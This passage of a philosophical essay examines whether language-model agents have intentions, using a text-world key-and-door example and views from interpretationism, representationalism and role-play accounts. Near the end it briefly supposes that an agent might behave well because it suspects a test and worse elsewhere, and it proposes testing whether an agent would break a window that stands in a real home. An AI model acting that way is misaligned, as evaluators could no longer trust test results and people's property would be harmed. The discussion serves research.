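The model isn't committed to one ending, because features for "rabbit", "grab it" and "habit" are active together and all influence the line. The program then picks each token partly at random, so if the model wrote the couplet ten times, it might end with "rabbit" in seven. By contrast, a person who intended to holiday in Denmark would not also intend to spend the same week in Thailand. Williams thinks researchers may yet find a representation that settles the choice, but suspects that models often don't need one, since a bias towards a good answer is enough for their tasks.

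Williams therefore calls the result mixed and doubts that the question has a clear yes-or-no answer. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that the method itself, matching internal states to the typical roles of beliefs, desires and intentions, is unreliable without evidence from behaviour.

An agent's commitment might also come from the text it writes, rather than from its activations. Features for "kitchen" and "cellar" may both be active while the model chooses where to look for a key, but once it has written "I'll get the kitchen key", only that choice is in the text. If the model treats that sentence as settled in later steps, the agent as a whole could be committed even though no single representation in the network encodes the commitment. Written plans often don't constrain later steps enough for this, as the ALFWorld runs showed. Researchers could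 measure the strength of the commitment by running the two-key test twice, once with the sentence in the agent's history and once without it.

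## Do these agents have intentions of their own?

Suppose an agent fetches the key and gets into the study, changes its route if the key has moved, and stops looking if someone melts the key. Some philosophers would say that the agent intended to get the key. Others would say that only the user intended anything, that the intention belonged to a character the model was playing, or that there was no intention at all. They disagree about what an intention is and what counts as the agent, so the same run can fit several views. Most of them write mainly about beliefs and desires, so their arguments need an extra step to reach intentions, which on Bratman's account also involve commitment.

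### The argument from behaviour

Interpretationism, a view that goes back to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, makes the answer depend on how well an explanation works. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply it to language models. For the key, the argument would be:

1. A system has an intention if and only if supposing that it has one explains its behaviour well.
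2. Supposing that the agent intends to get the key explains its behaviour well.
3. So the agent intends to get the key.

Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power (the range of situations it covers) and its tractability (how easily it yields predictions). "The apple wants to reach the ground" is easy to use but has almost no power, because nothing except the fall tells us when the apple wants this. In the three-room world, three explanations of the agent might compare like this:

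| Explanation | Accuracy | Power | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the network's output from its weights | Very high | Covers every situation | Far too long to do by hand |
| It repeats five memorised commands | High while the key stays in the kitchen | Fails if the key moves | Very easy |
| It intends to get the key to open the door | Fairly high | Covers moved keys and open doors | Easy |

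Text worlds are useful for this question because an experimenter can directly test how well an explanation accounts for what an agent does. In Arghal and colleagues' grids, for example, whether the agent took the key depended largely on whether there was a door. A goal explains this better than a general liking for keys.

The three-room world is too small to make the argument convincing. It has only seven possible states, so the table of best actions predicts a good agent perfectly and is as easy to use as an assumed intention, which therefore adds little. Nobody can write such a table for a large game, and assuming that the agent is looking for the silver key may be the only practical way to predict its next twenty commands.

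We explain people's behavior by their intentions even though they sometimes shiver or misspeak without meaning to. But if a model were inconsistent about everything, Lederman and Mahowald say, interpretationists would deny that it had beliefs. So the answer can differ between models. Gumaan's small models tended to repeat a call that had just failed, and copying explains that better than any intention. It is much harder to leave the keys out of an explanation of how Claude Opus 5 finished the three-key dungeon.

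Critics say that interpretationism attributes minds too freely, since we can also predict a chess computer by supposing that it wants to win. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, replies that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only chess, while a language model's cover almost everything people write about, and the model can combine them. Lederman and Mahowald accept a liberal standard, pointing out that on many philosophical views spiders and fish also have beliefs and intentions.

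### The argument from stored goals

Representationalists hold that a belief or desire is an internal state with a content and the right causal role, so suitable behaviour alone is not enough. The philosopher Jerry Fodor set three conditions: the states must have contents that we can assess against the world, they must have causal powers, and everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires must largely hold for them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the characters in Smallville meet all three, because their memories are English sentences that affect what the characters do and that an observer can use to predict their behaviour.

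A similar argument for intentions would start from the characters' plans:

1. An agent intends to do something if it has a state that represents doing it and that guides its later actions and planning.
2. A Smallville character's plan for the day is such a state, because the scaffold stores it and the model acts on it unless something new comes up.
3. So the character intends to do what its plan describes.

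The Valentine's party somewhat supports premise 2, since the characters who were interested but had no plan to go did not attend. The ALFWorld agents fit the premise badly because their written plans did not guide action reliably enough. A scaffold can enforce a plan item by item, but then ordinary software supplies much of the commitment to the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept this because they count the scaffold as part of the agent.

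Some theories set a standard that these agents would probably fail. Psychofunctionalism defines mental states by the roles psychologists find they play in humans. Shevlin describes one such account, on which evidence against a belief makes the believer feel bad, and beliefs grow stronger if left alone. He replies that the right standard depends on what we want to explain. A biologist who studies vision in all animals would not require an animal to have the kind of light receptor found in vertebrates to count as seeing.

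### Does an intention require consciousness?

None of the features in Bratman's account is a feeling, and experience plays no part in the two arguments above. Lederman and Mahowald say that interpretationism does not require a system to be conscious. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) likewise say that a system with some form of agency need not be conscious.

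Other philosophers do connect mental states such as intention, belief and desire to consciousness. John Searle held that genuine intentionality, a mental state's being about something, requires consciousness. An intention to get the key is about the key, so on Searle's view an agent without consciousness could not have one. For Eric Schwitzgebel, believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain experiences, and a system with only the other dispositions would be a borderline believer. According to the hedonic theory of desire, wanting something to be so is being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini name Smithies and Lin as philosophers who argue that states such as knowledge and desire require consciousness, and call this a minority position.

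They argue against such views by imagining an advanced alien species. We could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious. They also think that someone could want to do their duty without taking any pleasure in it. Experiments with keys and doors cannot settle this dispute, because they measure what an agent does and represents, and both sides can accept the results.

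### Representing the world without stable goals

Beliefs, desires and intentions require both internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask separately whether language models have each of these.

Millière and Buckner answer yes to the first question. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on moves from the board game Othello without telling it the rules. A probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. They report that when researchers edited the activations to flip a square, the network's next move changed to fit the altered board. This is better causal evidence than anyone has obtained for the decoded maps of text-world grids. But Millière and Buckner see no evidence that the network plays out future moves on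 its internal board, so it may represent the game without planning.

Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on the second question suggestive but inconclusive. Coding agents split a task into sub-goals, write a plan, follow it and revise it when a test fails. Models also adapt to their role in economic games. In one game, a proposer offers to split some money and a responder accepts or refuses. GPT-4 asked for a smaller share as responder when it had already played the proposer.

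The main reason to doubt that these agents have intentions is that small changes in wording can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see its actions as serving one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each session might create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different behaviour.

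These replies predict different behavior when the user's wishes change during a run. An agent that wants to please the user should drop its old goal, while an agent whose only goal is the one it started with should keep it. When Menon and colleagues edited the goal in their trading agents' system prompt, only some of the agents switched, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched only with reasoning turned on. Neither reply seems to fit every model, or even Claude Sonnet 4.5 both with and without reasoning.

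Goldstein and Levinstein recommend testing whether a model's strategy in a game stays the same when the prompt changes. Arghal and colleagues ran a similar test with mirrored and rotated grids, but they varied the layout, not the wording.

### Is the model playing a character?

On another view, the text does contain a goal, but the goal does not belong to the model. Andreas illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of statements A, one third believe a different set B, and one third believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles that did not name their authors.

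The network learned to imitate individual authors, although the network as a whole believed neither A nor B. It wrote articles consistent with an A author 31% of the time and with a B author 33% of the time, while the rest fitted only the authors who believed everything. By the fifth statement of an article, a linear classifier could identify the type of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for A articles, 89% of the statements it produced were A statements.

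For a language-model agent, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training teaches a model to continue texts by many writers with conflicting beliefs and goals.
2. To do this well, it infers what the writer of the current text believes and wants, and continues accordingly.
3. So any goal in the text belongs to the simulated writer, and the model as a whole does not have it.

In Smallville, one model produced 25 characters with different plans, much as a novelist would. Some agents in *TALES* also behaved more like writers than players, because they wrote the game's replies as well as their own commands.

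In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed a related view, that chatbots play roles. Shevlin explains that this view lets people use words like "belief" and "goal" to predict a chatbot's behavior without taking those words literally. Shanahan and colleagues avoid strong claims about what underlies the role-play, but Shevlin also considers a stronger version of the view, in which the model has no mental states at all.

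Shevlin objects that role play usually involves a player. An improvised character sounds angry because a real actor intends to make it sound angry. If a model has no intentions, something else must explain why its characters are so consistent. Patterns in human writing might explain it, just as the Surrealists produced understandable stories by having each person add to a text while seeing only part of it. Shevlin thinks this explanation fits older models well but not current assistants, which keep a steady personality while they search the web, take in new information and work with other agents.

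Consistency is a real difference, but it doesn't prove on its own that there is an actor. Andreas's small network imitated type-A authors quite consistently, and few people would say that it intended to. An agent that changes its plan when something unexpected happens in the world is harder to explain as role-play, because whether its next line works then depends on the world.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer a test for separating agents from puppets. A marionette may move exactly like someone with beliefs and desires, but each movement is explained by the puppeteer's thoughts about it. They argue on the same grounds that characters in novels have no beliefs or desires. A Smallville character such as Isabella passes the test if the agent is the model and scaffold together, because no outside person decides each action. If the model is instead treated as a separate thing that thinks about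 what Isabella would do, she is its puppet, and any intention would belong to the model.

### Is it only the user's goal?

If the agent in the three-room world wants anything, it wants to get into the study because the user told it to. One could argue that an intention is an agent's own only if its goal does not come from outside, so this one belongs to the user. Goldstein and Levinstein say that attributing desires to agents is more complicated because their goals come from outside.

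The philosopher Patrick Butlin, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, distinguishes having agency from having desires. A system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for their instrumental value, meaning that they help achieve a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. On this view, many language-model agents have agency, but most lack desires in the full sense because their designers specify their goals.

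Where a goal comes from seems to matter less for intentions. A locksmith hired to open the study intends to open it, even though the customer chose the job. The customer may not know how the lock works and need not intend the use of any particular tool. Similarly, a user who types "get into the study" may not know there is a key. If the agent finds the locked door and looks for a key, the user's intention cannot explain that sub-goal in detail. The evidence is weaker in Arghal and colleagues' grids, because their prompt explained what to do with the key.

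Agents also sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them, such as the unfounded to-dos that Min and Chen found in compaction summaries. These goals were mistakes, so they are not signs of independence.

Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that generates random prompts and happens to produce a sensible one. The model would respond as usual, even though no user meant anything by the prompt. An agent that received "get into the study" in this way would presumably still fetch the key, though there would be no user to have the intention.

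### Is there a lasting agent to have the intention?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating language-model agents as normal agents. Their premises are that an agent must meet four conditions of identity, and that these systems don't reliably meet any of them. Experiments in text worlds bear on all four:

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence from simulated worlds |
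|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | We can tell the agent from its environment | Some models in *TALES* wrote the game's replies themselves |
| Continuity | It remains the same agent during a run | Some trading agents kept their goal for 64 steps, while others drifted |
| Persistence | It remains the same agent from one run to the next | A new run starts afresh unless the scaffold loads old notes |
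| Consistency | Its descriptions and actions don't contradict one another | ALFWorld agents often departed from their written plans |

Perrier and Bennett trace the problem to the language model. It stores nothing between calls, its output is partly random, small changes in wording can have large effects, and it receives everything as text. Putting the history back into the prompt helps, but they say it does not solve the problem, because shortening or rearranging that history can change the apparent agent.

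This argument is strong against treating the model alone as a lasting agent. It is weaker if the agent includes its scaffold, since a system can retain information even if one of its parts does not. An intention to fetch a key also has to last for only a few actions. Starting afresh in the next run would matter for an intention to finish the game tomorrow, but it doesn't show that the agent had no intention today. The scaffold's ability to rewrite the history is a more serious problem. If an agent kept a commitment only because nobody had edited it out, that commitment would be much easier to change than a person's. Perrier and Bennett want developers to measure these properties before, during and after deployment, which would allow some agents to score better than others.

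### Can the agent mean a key?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny more directly that models have intentions. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words have meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models cannot have them, so what models write is meaningless.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees a baseball bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would say her statement is false, which suggests that her intention fixed what "bat" meant. Such intentions may be implicit, consisting in the way an internal representation leads to speech, and need not be conscious thoughts about language.

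The second premise matters more for the key, because the agent cannot intend to get a key if nothing in the model is about keys. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that the model receives the same numerical code for "bat" whether the writer meant the animal or the club. They add that the model learns only to predict tokens, so any implicit intention it has would be to predict the next one.

The point about codes applies only to the start of the process. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that later layers update each token's representation with information from the surrounding text, so "bat" beside "cave" can end up with different activations from "bat" beside "cricket". The point about training is open to the objection that it commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because saying what training rewarded does not fully describe what the trained system does. Later training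 also rewards other things.

Lederman and Mahowald argue in the opposite direction, from reference to intentions. In their example, a model writes a story in which the revolutionary Robespierre appears under the invented name Marion Starlight. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody in the training data used it for him. On a standard theory, giving someone a new name requires an intention to refer to them, so if the name does refer, that is some evidence that the model has intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that it refers, so the example would not persuade them.

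A text world could provide evidence that depends less on how a reader interprets the words. Suppose a door key and a loose piano key are on the kitchen table, and the game responds to "take key" by prompting the agent to choose one. If the agent chooses the door key when it has to enter the study and the piano key when it has to repair the piano, its actions distinguish the two meanings of "key". A critic could still deny that the agent intends to refer to either object.

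### Should researchers look inside or watch the agent?

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposed a research programme called propositional interpretability. As Millière and Buckner describe it, researchers would look for "generalized propositional attitudes" in AI systems, states that resemble human beliefs and desires but don't share all their features. In the three-room world, they might look for a state that represents having the key and functions as a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein expect internal evidence to become decisive for representationalists, because researchers have complete access to a model's activations.

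*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, by Friedman and Duede (2026), argues that behaviour must come first, because different mental states can produce similar probe results and only behaviour across varied situations can tell them apart. For example, a person may *accept* something for a practical purpose without believing it. Both states guide action, so a probe might not separate them. But acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief should respond mainly to evidence.

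Iwan Williams doubts that a model with several rhymes active at once is committed to any of them. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B in mind and choose a Plan A that leaves it open. Their reply is a fair warning against reading too much into activations. But a person with a backup has still settled on one plan, while the model's rhyme may depend on a random choice between tokens. In a text-based world with keys in the kitchen and the cellar, an agent with a real Plan B should go for one key and try the other only if the first attempt fails.

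The grid experiments support their caution, because a researcher who relied on the probe alone would have overstated the role of the decoded map.

Behavioural evidence has limits too. Bellot and colleagues showed that agents with different beliefs can act alike in every case an observer has seen. An agent that keeps to its decision can also look just like one that decides afresh at every step. Evidence from inside the model could help to tell such agents apart, once researchers have used behaviour to work out which alternatives are worth testing. Friedman and Duede accept a role for such work but do not think it is the largest part of the answer. They would also be willing to study many practical questions about models without deciding whether models have mental states.

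### What changes if the agent knows it is in a game?

The study, the door and the key exist only as entries in a program. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this doesn't rule out beliefs and desires. A person placed in a simulation would still have them, even though they would perceive and act on only simulated objects. The same should be true of intentions.

A player can know that a world is simulated and still have intentions about it. People who play *Zork* know that there is no real lantern, but they still intend to get the game to register that their character has it. An agent that knows it is playing might have the same kind of intention. Or it might treat the instruction as a request to write what a good player would write, which would fit the role-play view.

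Some models clearly recognise particular games, as GPT-6 Astra did with *Zork*, and prompts often say that the task is a game. But recognising a game doesn't mean that a model keeps track of what is real throughout a run. The distinction between belief and acceptance also applies here. For the purposes of the game, an agent may accept that there is a key in the kitchen without believing that the kitchen exists.

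It is risky to predict what an agent would do elsewhere from what it does in a game. Someone who breaks into houses in a video game may have no inclination to do so in real life, and an agent that smashes a window in a text adventure may likewise be following the conventions of such games. An agent could also behave well in a game because it suspects a test, and behave worse elsewhere.

An experimenter could present the same rooms both as a text adventure and as live reports from a robot in someone's home, and offer a shortcut, such as breaking a window, that would do real damage only in the second case. An agent that breaks the window only in the game is distinguishing between the two. If it breaks the window in both, it may not care about the damage, or it may not believe that there is a robot. As Perrier and Bennett point out, such an agent receives descriptions of objects and never senses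 them, so it would have to judge from the text alone whether the house was real.
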